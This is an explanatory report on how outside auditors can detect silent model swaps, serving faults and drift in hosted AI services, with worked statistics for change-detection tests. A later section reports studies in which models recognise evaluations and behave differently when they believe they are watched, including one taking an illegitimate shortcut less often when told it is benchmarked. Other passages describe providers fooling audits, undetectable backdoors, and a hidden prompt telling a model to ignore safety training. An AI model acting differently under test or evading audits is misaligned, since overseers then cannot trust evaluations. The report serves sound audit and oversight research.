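# Auditing deployed AI systems whose internals are controlled by third parties

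## What an outside auditor can see

Outside auditors of AI check whether a system does its job, but they have no access to the parts that produce its answers. Many organisations are in this position with systems they use every day. They send text over the internet to a large language model (a program that generates text one fragment, or token, at a time) and get text back. Third parties own the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it writes), run the software around them, and decide when either will change.

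An insurer might use an AI assistant to read incoming claims, compare them with the policy and draft decisions for a human claims handler. The insurer's engineers built the assistant around a model that an AI developer trained and a cloud company hosts. The insurer is the deployer because it uses the AI in its own work and is responsible to claimants for the results. The developer and the cloud company are both providers because each controls some of the internals. An outside auditor is anyone who checks the assistant without seeing those internals, such as a regulator, a university researcher or even the insurer's own quality team.

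### One request, layer by layer

When a water damage claim arrives, the handler presses a button in the insurer's claims application. The insurer controls this layer of the system, and the application's database holds both the handler's request and the response if someone set it up to store them.

The application passes the claim to the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) defines this as everything around the model: the standing instructions (the "system prompt", which users don't normally see), the tools the model can call, how tool results return to it, and the trimming of overly long conversations. The insurer's harness looks up the customer's policy, attaches the relevant pages and adds an instruction to cite the clause behind each decision. Because the insurer built the harness, it can keep every past version. If it had bought a finished claims product instead, the vendor would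 control the harness, and the insurer might never see the full text that reaches the model.

The request now leaves the insurer's network for an endpoint, which is one model as served by one provider at one network address. There the provider can add its own settings and instructions, such as a temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each token), a penalty for repeated words, or a default system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting swapped models, treats these as things honest providers do, usually without documenting them. Its survey of endpoints for two openly available models found 26 that served the model plainly. Another ten compressed the weights to roughly four bits per number, inserted a system prompt, or ignored the user's requested temperature.

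A router then picks a group of servers. Outsiders rarely see this layer, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes it. Anthropic serves its Claude models through its own service and two outside clouds, on three families of chip. Its routing is "sticky", meaning that once a server has handled a request, follow-up requests tend to go to the same server. Two of the insurer's handlers could therefore get answers of different quality in the same hour from what is nominally the same model. Only the provider's records would show which server each had reached.

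Deployed AI systems usually include a safety filter, a separate program that can block a request or a reply. Whoever runs the service controls the filter and any record of what it blocked. If the assistant refuses to discuss a claimant's injuries, the refusal may have come from the filter or from the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who sees only outputs cannot study the two separately.

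Below the filter, the serving software uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token and picks one. The chips do the arithmetic at a precision the provider chooses. The draft decision then goes back up through the harness, which may reformat it or pass it to a second model for review, before it reaches the handler's screen.

Documentation from Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, shows how the records are split between different parties on Bedrock, its model-hosting service. According to *Data protection*, AWS copies a developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither Bedrock's logs nor the customers' prompts and answers. *Data retention* adds that where a model permits zero retention, AWS does not keep the text either. For a few models, the developer requires human review, so AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days for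 its own reviewers but does not share them with the developer. The customer can keep a log, but *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that this logging is off by default and covers only one of the routes into the service. Each entry holds the time, the region, the model's identifier, the text in both directions and the token counts, but has no field for the chip, the serving software or the numerical precision.

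If the insurer never turned on its log and its own application kept only final decisions, it is quite possible that nobody has last month's drafts.

### How such a system fails unseen

Buyers worry most about substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that covertly runs a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. The provider may do this to save money, since a smaller model or a compressed copy of the right one costs less to run, or to relieve congestion by sending requests to a less busy variant. It can do this to only a tenth of the traffic, in which case no single answer reveals the substitution.

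An update is supposed to replace the model openly. Microsoft lets customers of the models it hosts move to each new default version as it appears, move only when their current version expires, or opt out, in which case the deployment stops working when its version retires. For OpenAI's models, it promises at least two weeks' notice of a new default and warns that behaviour may change afterwards. A silent update replaces the model without notice. Many services sell "pinned" versions as protection against this, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) observes that outsiders therefore do little to monitor them. But a pin is only a promise to keep the model the same, and the software that runs it can still break.

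A serving fault occurs when a system runs the right weights incorrectly. Three such bugs degraded some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting.

A harness change can do as much damage even when every provider behaves impeccably. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites more than two releases a day for popular harnesses, most of them changing prompts, tools or the handling of context. The published test closest to the insurer's situation is *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which ran four models in five harnesses on cases about banking conduct rules, with 156 cases for each pairing. One model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, got 93.6% of cases right when a reviewer step checked its work and 82.1% when it could reach the bank's policy only by searching for it. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the choice of harness made no detectable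 difference. This is limited evidence that harness effects differ between models, since the formal test for such a difference fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.07). *What Does a Harness Buy?* also criticizes published comparisons for not checking whether swapping the harness changes a score more than rerunning the same one does. Its own reruns did find real effects in particular pairings, but their direction depended on the model. An insurer that edits its search tool therefore has little basis for predicting the result from others' experience.

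Drift can happen without anyone editing the system. Microsoft gives an invented example in which a staff assistant tells an employee that she has 15 days of annual leave, although the company raised the figure to 20 the week before. The answer is wrong even though the storage works, the search index responds and the model generates text without errors. For the insurer, drift might come from a new flood exclusion, a jump in repair costs, or a storm that brings in claims unlike any in the original tests.

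Comparing today's answers with last year's will not expose a system that never worked as claimed, because last year's answers were just as bad. The insurer may have piloted the assistant on tidy claims with complete paperwork. The vendor may have quoted a benchmark score that meant less than it seemed to. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found that systems for automatically improving a harness kept discovering the same shortcuts in the benchmarks, such as a correct answer choice that recurred throughout one mathematics test. Even when nobody cheats, models do not always perform in real use as testing led people to expect, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drawing on earlier field experience. To catch such a system, an auditor needs a standard independent of it, such as a set of claims for which experienced adjusters have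 already settled the right decision.

### Change and degradation

A change is any difference in the model, the serving software or the harness. Degradation is a drop in how well the system does the deployer's task. People often confuse the two, but either can happen without the other.

In 2023, many readers took a paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou to show that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that the findings contained no evidence of lost capability. GPT-4 was responding differently to certain prompts, they argued, and slightly different prompts would restore its earlier performance. They distinguished what a model can do under some prompt from what it does under the prompt it is given. They did not think this excused OpenAI, because knowing that the capability remains is little comfort to a customer whose workflow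 has stopped working.

Suppose the new version of the insurer's model writes clearer letters and reasons better about liability, but now opens with a courteous sentence where the insurer's software expects a number. The claims assistant works much worse, even though the model has improved by most measures. Such mixed results are common. In July 2023, OpenAI staff conceded that most of their metrics for GPT-4 had improved but performance on some tasks might have got worse, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

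Drift is the reverse case, in which performance falls while every component stays the same. A tool that checks only for changes to the model will flag a harmless software upgrade but miss drift throughout the flood season.

### Levels of access

What an auditor can find out depends on the access the provider grants. With black-box access, the auditor submits inputs of their choice and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information. For a hosted language model, this is usually log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token. Of the eleven services Cai and colleagues tabulated in March 2025, seven returned log probabilities for at least one token at each step, and four, including AWS Bedrock, returned none. White-box access includes the weights and code, so the auditor can run the model, examine its internals and retrain it.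 Casper and colleagues add a fourth category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results, all of which a provider can share without giving access to the model itself.

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the least an auditor should have, because it produces concrete evidence about the specific system under audit and because queries to an AI system are easier to repeat than a firm's hiring decisions. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong for a service that someone else controls. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends them to the genuine model, while giving ordinary customers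 a cheaper one. Even if the provider is honest, a researcher who queries the endpoint directly bypasses the insurer's harness and so tests a different system from the one that decides claims.

Casper and colleagues raise a different objection, that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a black-box audit finds only the failures its designer thought to look for. This matters most to an auditor who wants assurance that a rare and dangerous behaviour is absent. An insurer can learn a good deal from outputs alone about whether its claims decisions have got worse, but it usually won't be able to tell which layer is responsible.

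To recognise a change from outside, an auditor also needs a reference to compare against, either a trusted copy of the model or an earlier sample of its output. If the developer has published the weights, the auditor can run a copy on its own machines. If not, the only reference is text that somebody collected from the service before the change.

A good test has a low false-alarm rate and high power. The false-alarm rate is how often the test signals a change when there was none, and power is how often it signals a change when there was one. An insurer that runs a test every day with a false-alarm rate of 5% should expect about 18 alarms a year from a service that never changes, which is probably enough for its staff to stop reading them. An auditor could avoid false alarms entirely by using a test that never signals a change, but that test would have no power. This trade-off is harder to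 manage when honest providers don't document their settings. *API-TAIL* explains that an auditor who compares an endpoint with one exact reference may accuse a provider that only uses a different temperature, while an auditor who allows for every legitimate setting may miss real substitutions.

### If the answers got worse

Suppose that one Tuesday in March the insurer's assistant starts to overlook an exclusion in some household policies. An outsider could see signs of this in several ways. A behavioural test, in which the auditor repeatedly sends a fixed set of inputs, would detect the fault if the inputs covered that exclusion. The insurer's logs would contain the faulty drafts. Overturned decisions and successful appeals would show the harm, though months late. Handlers and claimants might complain, and the provider might publish a statement, as Anthropic did on its public status page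 with *Model output quality* (2025). Each party could work out quite different things from its own position.

| Party | Could know | Could not know without help |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | The decision and the stated reason | Whether similar claimants fared better |
| Claims handler | That drafts need more correcting than they used to | Whether the model, the harness or an odd run of claims is to blame |
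| Insurer | Every harness version; the drafts, if it logged them; appeals | Whether the weights, serving software or routing changed |
| Cloud company | What it deployed on Tuesday, and where it routed each request | Which drafts misread a household policy |
| Model developer | Which weights it delivered, and how they scored in its own tests | What the insurer asked and what came back |
| Regulator or researcher | How the endpoint answers test questions; public statements | How the full assistant treats real claims |

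Having one company both develop and host the model would only partly close the gap. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls limited when its engineers could look at the conversations they needed to reproduce bugs on its own platform. In the insurer's case, the cloud company has a list of Tuesday's deployments and the insurer has a list of that day's mistakes, but neither has an obvious reason to ask for the other's list.

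## What can be inferred from outputs alone

An auditor with black-box access can compare the service's current answers with a set of reference answers. Deciding whether two such samples came from the same source is called a two-sample problem, and *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) formulates it for language models. The auditor fixes a list of prompts and how often to send each one. P denotes the reference's probability of giving each possible answer to each prompt, and Q denotes the live service's. The null hypothesis is that P and Q are identical. The auditor sets the false-alarm rate beforehand, usually at 5%, then collects N answers from each source and tests whether the two samples differ by more than two samples from P usually would.

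An auditor cannot compare P and Q answer by answer, because there are too many possible answers. Llama 3 picks from 128,256 tokens at each step, so the number of possible 250-token answers to a single prompt has more than 1,200 digits. The auditor has to reduce each answer to something simpler, such as whether it is right. Gao and colleagues consider this a coarse measure, because a service can change a great deal while its share of right answers stays the same. Their test compares the wording itself, and in simulations it had a median power of 77.4% with about ten answers per prompt. But a test of wording can also react to a harmless change of tone. An insurer that wants to know whether its claims decisions have got worse is better off counting right answers, although this requires a larger sample.

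### How many requests it takes

Suppose the auditor sends n requests in March and another n in April, and scores each answer as a success or a failure. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5% and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. The term in square brackets represents the random variation in the two periods. The denominator is the square of the difference between the two periods' rates, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of requests needed.

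The gap is often small because a fault affects only some requests. One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 affected 0.8% of a model's requests at first and 16% in its worst hour. If such a fault cut success from 90% to 60% on the requests it affected and had no effect on the rest, overall success would fall by 0.24 percentage points at first and 4.8 points in the worst hour.

| Share of requests with the fault | Overall success rate | Requests needed in each period |
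|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 89.76% | about 248,000 |
| 5% | 88.5% | about 6,700 |
| 16% | 85.2% | about 735 |
| 100% | 60% | about 29 |

An insurer with 500 claims a day would collect 735 in a day and a half, but it would need sixteen months to collect 248,000 and another sixteen for the other period. Cai and colleagues measured this kind of dilution when they tried the test from *Model Equality Testing* against a provider that substitutes another model at random. With a fifth of the samples substituted, power fell to about 5%, which is no better than ignoring the answers and raising an alarm at random one time in twenty.

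An auditor can often manage with fewer requests than the table lists. A long record of earlier answers gives a precise estimate of p₁ and roughly halves the number needed. Sending the same questions in both periods also helps, because the questions are then equally hard in both. The largest reduction comes from knowing which inputs the fault affects. If it affects only very long claims, an auditor who tests only those claims needs 29 requests per period, whatever their share of traffic.

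### Requests that share a server

The formula treats every request as a fresh draw from all the provider's servers. Sticky routing, which keeps a user on one server, breaks this assumption. An auditor who sends 735 requests over one connection may have sampled only one server, in which case the results don't measure the service as a whole. If 16% of the servers have the fault, there is an 84% chance that all 735 requests go to a healthy server and the auditor sees nothing wrong. Another auditor running the same test at the same time could reach a faulty server on every request and, if the fault ruins every answer, see a total failure.

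An auditor can improve the chance of reaching a faulty server by opening more connections, provided each one gets a new server, but not by sending more requests over the same connection. For a 95% chance of reaching at least one faulty server, the auditor needs 18 connections if 16% of servers have the fault and 373 if 0.8% do.

Sticky routing can even help the auditor. A faulty server is easy to detect from its own results, so scoring each connection separately works better than pooling them. With 373 connections, a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 19 healthy ones by chance, while only about three would be faulty, so the threshold has to be much stricter. Meeting it takes roughly 80 requests per connection, or 30,000 in all, compared with 248,000 for the pooled comparison. However, an outsider may not know what the routing is tied to. If it depends on the account or the region, 373 connections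 from one office could all reach the same server.

### Checking every hour

A service can change after it passes a test, so auditors test repeatedly. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, puts the cost of hourly checks on GPT-4.1 at $0.14 a year with a method that reads log probabilities. But more frequent testing produces more false alarms. A test that gives 18 false alarms a year when run daily gives about 438 when run hourly. Even when run daily, it has a 51% chance of giving at least one false alarm in two weeks.

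Repeated testing raises the risk of a false alarm even when the auditor pools the data. If the auditor adds each day's answers to the earlier ones, retests the full set at the 5% level, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm reaches about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten, and it keeps rising.

An auditor can detect a drop in accuracy with a cumulative-sum chart, a method factories have used since the 1950s. The chart keeps a running score that rises with each wrong answer and falls with each right one, but never below zero. The points for each answer are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the fault to its probability without it. If a fault lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%, a wrong answer adds 1.39 (ln(0.4/0.1)) and a right one subtracts 0.41. With the alarm set at 9.2, false alarms come at least 10,000 answers apart on average,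 and a fault affecting every request is detected after about 30 answers. If the fault affects only 16% of requests, detection takes around 750 answers, with the points recalculated for the smaller overall drop.

Other tests remain valid whenever the auditor stops, and they are easiest to understand as bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the success rate is still 90%. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 4, and each right answer multiplies it by two-thirds. If the success rate is still 90%, the bet is fair (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1), so the stake has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every answer, stop at any time, and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the entire run.

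The bet is slow to detect a fault that begins after a long period of normal performance. After a hundred answers at the normal success rate, the stake has shrunk to less than a billionth of its starting value, and a fault that begins then takes about 80 more answers to detect. The cumulative-sum chart is in effect the same bet with a minimum stake, so it reacts quickly at any time, but it will eventually give a false alarm. The chart therefore suits a deployer that monitors a service for years, while the bet suits a one-off audit or a dispute with a provider in which somebody must defend the 5% limit on false alarms. Both methods assume that answers are independent, which may not hold when they come from shared servers.

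### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that 1% of checks follow a real change in the system. In 1,000 checks, a test with 80% power catches eight of the ten real changes. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the other 990 checks produce about 50 false alarms. Only about 14% of alarms are therefore correct, because real changes are so rare that even a sound test produces more false alarms than true ones.

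If a second, independent test of the same quality also raises an alarm, the probability that the change is real rises to about 72%. For every 1,000 checks, 6.4 double alarms are real and 2.5 are false. However, requiring both alarms catches only 64% of real changes.

Making tests independent is also harder than it sounds. Two tests that share a reference sample can fail together if the service happened to be behaving unusually when the auditor collected it. Using different prompts and a different reference sample is safer. Repeating the same test with fresh requests helps rule out chance, since a lasting change should show up again, though an intermittent routing fault may well not. Hourly monitoring especially needs confirmation. If the service changes once a year, an alarm from a single check at the 5% level is correct about one time in 550.

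### Accuracy without right answers

So far the auditor has been able to tell a success from a failure, which requires information beyond the outputs. Suppose the claims assistant approves 70 claims out of 100, and 70 of the 100 deserve approval. With that same approval rate, it could be right every time, if it approved the 70 good claims, or 40% of the time, if it approved all 30 bad claims and refused 30 good ones.

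Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating a model's accuracy on new data without correct answers is as hard as finding the best possible predictor for that data, unless one assumes something about how the data have changed. Their method, which makes such an assumption, uses old cases with known answers to set a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new cases above that threshold is their estimate of the model's accuracy on the new data.

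This method works as long as the relationship between confidence and correctness stays the same. It would fail the insurer when a new flood exclusion takes effect, because the assistant can be as confident as it was last month in answers that the new policy has made wrong. The method also needs confidence scores, which many services don't return.

Getting correct answers for a sample of cases is usually easier than defending an assumption. If experienced adjusters determine the correct outcomes for 100 randomly chosen claims and the system matches about 90% of them, its estimated accuracy has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points either way. With 400 claims, the margin is roughly three points.

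### When the service recognises the test

Every calculation above also assumes that the service treats the auditor's requests like anyone else's. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, recount a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Japanese regulators searched the library for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the advertisements that came up, so the regulators' searches made the platform look cleaner than it was.

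A provider may need to falsify only a few answers to mislead an audit. Godinot and colleagues calculate that when an audit compares the approval rates of two groups of people, using 200 yes-or-no decisions for each, a provider can hide a gap of one percentage point by altering two answers.

A language model may also recognise a test without the provider doing anything. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked twelve models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. Because it asked the models outright, the paper treats these scores as an upper limit on what a model would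 notice unprompted.

A model's recognition that it is being tested spoils the test only if it changes the model's answers. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the newest evidence, a study that OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November 2026. It compared how six models behaved in a safety test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real situations, taken from anonymised logs of the company's coding tool. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

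The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. Attempts in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. This is a correlation, and the test cases only approximately matched the real ones, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, it is evidence against the common belief that models behave better when they recognise a test.

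One newer model seems to behave better when told it is being tested. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the top of the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The results come from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

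The evidence from smaller open models is less clear. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent 35 of them harmful requests with different introductions. Compliance fell by an average of 4.8 percentage points when the models were told that a grader would assess the reply, and by 5.8 points when they were told that the situation was real. On average, then, they were no more careful when they were told about a grader. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and introduction showed a statistically significant effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do next.

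An auditor also cannot rule out that a model recognizes a test just because its replies don't mention one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a signal inside each of six open models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance, yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to a set of test prompts gave no hint of this distinction. Reading that signal requires white-box access.

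If a model recognizes tests at a constant rate, this does little harm to an auditor who compares a service with its own past, because it shifts both samples alike. But OpenAI reports that each generation of its models is better at spotting tests, so an update can change the score even if the service handles real work as before. A shift of 10 to 37 points would be big enough to imitate or hide the 30-point fault assumed earlier.

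The obvious precaution is to test with real past claims instead of invented ones. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants test environments to be as realistic as possible. But according to Infobae, even simulations built from real conversations can be recognizable as simulations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results.

### The dispute over black-box access

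Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reach its decisions in a biased way, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Output tests have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers.

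An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards failure, and use this to search for bad cases instead of guessing. Retraining the model slightly can reveal harmful abilities that it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by letting auditors run any analysis they like on the model without being able to copy it. They also want every audit to state what access the auditors had, since a clean result means little without that information.

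*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some deliberate modifications to a model escape any black-box test that finishes in a practical amount of time, even if the sample size is increased. This result applies to skilled sabotage. Serving faults and cheaper substitute models are not designed to evade tests, so testing with ordinary claims will reveal any harm they do to such claims.

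*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which asks for black-box access only as a minimum, also notes two advantages of testing outputs. The same test can serve for many models because it doesn't rely on how a model works inside, and testing outputs avoids some of the risks of handing over a company's weights. How much access is enough depends largely on the audit's purpose. For the insurer's question about claims decisions, outputs with known right answers are the most direct evidence.

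Other research examines how much of the lost assurance an auditor can recover by using knowledge the provider doesn't have. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) considers a bad case for the auditor, in which the provider receives all the test questions at once and knows that they are a test. If the provider also knows which answers the auditor would find plausible, it can always choose a set of answers that looks both plausible and fair. A public benchmark therefore gives no protection, but a private set of cases with known answers gives some, because falsified answers will contradict it more often than honest mistakes would.

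How well an audit protects against cheating depends on how hard the task is. Where even unmanipulated models make many mistakes, a platform can pass off falsified answers as errors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues ran four comparisons on photographs of celebrities and US census data, with up to 5,000 test questions. The unfairness that a platform could hide shrank to nothing in only one comparison, which used the easy task of recognising smiles. In the other three, some unfairness stayed hidden even in the largest audits. Deciding insurance claims is probably closer to the hard end, since even experienced adjusters disagree about some claims.

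Godinot and colleagues try to hide the test itself. The provider must first answer a large pool of questions. The auditor then uses a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval to read a selection of the answers without revealing which ones. Among them are k "canaries", questions to which the auditor already has a trusted answer. If the provider falsifies m of n answers, and q is the probability that it fails to recognise a canary, then:

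chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

In the same 400-decision audit, with five canaries and q at 0.8, the provider alters 20 answers to hide a ten-point gap between the groups, and the auditor catches it 18% of the time. If the 400 decisions are secretly selected from a pool of 2,000, the formulas imply that the provider must alter about 310 answers to be 95% sure of passing, and the chance of catching it rises to 48%. On three real datasets the improvement was often about twofold, although these figures were also calculated from the formulas, not measured by detecting actual manipulation.

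The gain comes entirely from the safety margin. A provider that can't tell which answers the auditor will read has to alter extra answers in case of an unlucky draw. The published formula for that margin is cautious, so a real provider could probably alter fewer answers, and the gain would be smaller.

The protocol also needs a regulator with the power to impose it. An insurer has no such power over a cloud company, but it can get much of the same benefit by mixing claims its adjusters have already settled into the day's real ones. Both come from the same account, through the same harness and in the same format, so the provider has little basis for telling them apart.

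All of this depends on the auditor being trustworthy. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that colludes with one of several auditors. Its method checks each auditor's new reports against that auditor's own history.

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) compares what auditors can catch at different levels of disclosure. An auditor with only query access will miss a developer's manual edits to a model's parameters, while one with both the training data and the code will find them. But even with that access, an auditor can miss a developer who trains many models honestly and presents the one that happens to look best on the measure under audit. Rerunning the disclosed code on the disclosed data reproduces the chosen model exactly and reveals nothing about the others. The paper proposes that developers register in advance how they will choose a model, so that auditors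 can compare this plan with the code and data afterwards.

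## Laboratory trials of methods that detect a changed model

An auditor who reports a change in a live service seldom learns whether the report was right, because only the provider knows what changed. In the laboratory, researchers make the change themselves by compressing a model's weights, training it a little further, or answering some requests with a different model. They then count how often a method detects the change, and run the same method on an unaltered model to count false alarms.

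### Comparing the wording of answers

Gao and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of answers with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a kernel, k, which is a rule for scoring how alike two answers to the same prompt are. If p and p′ are two answers from the reference, q and q′ are two from the live service, and E means the average over all such pairs, then:

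MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

When both sets come from the same source, the three averages are equal and the distance is zero. The kernel they settled on counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i at which yᵢ = y′ᵢ

For example, a reference model might answer a one-word claims question with "covered" 90% of the time and "excluded" 10% of the time, while the live service splits 60% to 40%. Two reference answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), two live answers match 52% of the time, and one of each matches 58% of the time. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. To check whether chance could explain this distance, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random piles, recalculate the distance, and repeat this several hundred times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real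 one, the test signals a change.

In the trials, the position-by-position kernel had the most power with small samples, and it lost the least power as answers grew longer. It can miss some differences however many samples the auditor collects, because it doesn't account for how tokens combine. A stricter kernel that counts only complete matches between answers would in theory detect any difference given enough samples. But two 50-token answers almost never match completely, so a small sample will probably contain no matches.

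Gao and colleagues gave models 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages and collected ten 50-token continuations of each. The test's median power was 77.4%, but results varied widely with the type of change. The test was good at detecting compression to four or eight bits per weight and watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the choice of words. It was poor at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones, a difference few customers would object to.

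Those trials compared tokens, but many services return only text, so the auditor has to compare characters, about a thousand per answer, which is harder. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reference, the test detected a four-bit copy 100% of the time, a watermarked copy 32% of the time and an eight-bit copy 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. It always detected a swap for another developer's model, but it detected swaps for two of Llama 3.1 8B's close relatives only about 75% of the time.

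The same test detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. This held even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text. An auditor therefore doesn't have to guess the subject of the provider's update.

Cai and colleagues found compressed copies much harder to detect. On the smaller models they tried, the MMD test's power against an eight-bit copy stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, even when the copy produced every answer. The test had more power on larger models, but mixing in answers from the original model reduced that power, as the previous section described.

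Cai and colleagues also tried two simpler methods. The first was a classifier, a small model that learns from labelled examples to tell two sources of text apart. Earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy for different models and about 80% for models of different sizes from the same family. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 examples per version to distinguish four models from their compressed copies, but accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. The second method was to ask the model what it was. Models usually gave their family and developer, but they answered fewer than 5% of questions about their size or compression correctly. Other models usually claimed to be Llama when given a one-line system prompt stating that they were.

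### Ranking each answer against an authentic copy

The MMD test sends the same prompts repeatedly, which a dishonest provider could notice. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this by sending each prompt to the service only once and repeating it on their own machines.

The auditor picks 100 prompts from real conversations and gets one answer to each from the service. An authentic local copy of the model then answers each prompt 100 times and scores every answer, including the service's. At each position, the copy ranks all tokens from most to least likely to come next. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear in the answer. A top-ranked token adds ln 1 = 0, and one ranked twentieth adds about 3. Zhu and colleagues compared this score with four alternatives, and it separated models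 best.

The auditor then finds where the service's answer falls among the 100 local ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the service runs the genuine model, its answer is just one more draw from the same source and is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. Over many prompts, the positions should be evenly spread. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they are from that:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

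Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest position. With four prompts, evenly spaced positions of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give a statistic of 0.02. If the service's wording is unusual for the authentic copy on every prompt, the positions might be 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, which give 0.61. The statistic exceeds about 0.46 by chance one time in twenty.

Zhu and colleagues measured performance by varying the share of requests sent to a substitute model from none to all and averaging the test's power over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1, and random alarms at the 5% level would score 0.05. Against four-bit copies, the rank test scored 0.39 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.64 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.59 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50 for MMD on the same number of requests. Against eight-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, it scored 0.05, no better than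 random alarms. It scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when the substitute was the right model with a hidden system prompt telling it to ignore its safety training. It also beat MMD on models fine-tuned with 500 examples, and detected some change within the first pass through those examples.

Zhu and colleagues also checked how often the tests raise false alarms about honest providers. They moved the genuine models from one type of Nvidia chip to another and reran both tests. The false alarm rate should have been 5%, but it was 6% to 9% for the rank test and 8% to 14% for MMD. Formatting can distort MMD's results even more, because one missing space at the start of an answer shifts every later character. When the researchers restored such a space in one commercial endpoint's answers, MMD's alarm rate fell from 100% to 21%.

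The rank test works only where the auditor can run an authentic copy of the model, which rules out models whose weights are secret. Zhu and colleagues also haven't tested it against a provider that knows the method and uses the genuine model to answer prompts that would expose a substitute.

### Reading the first token's probabilities

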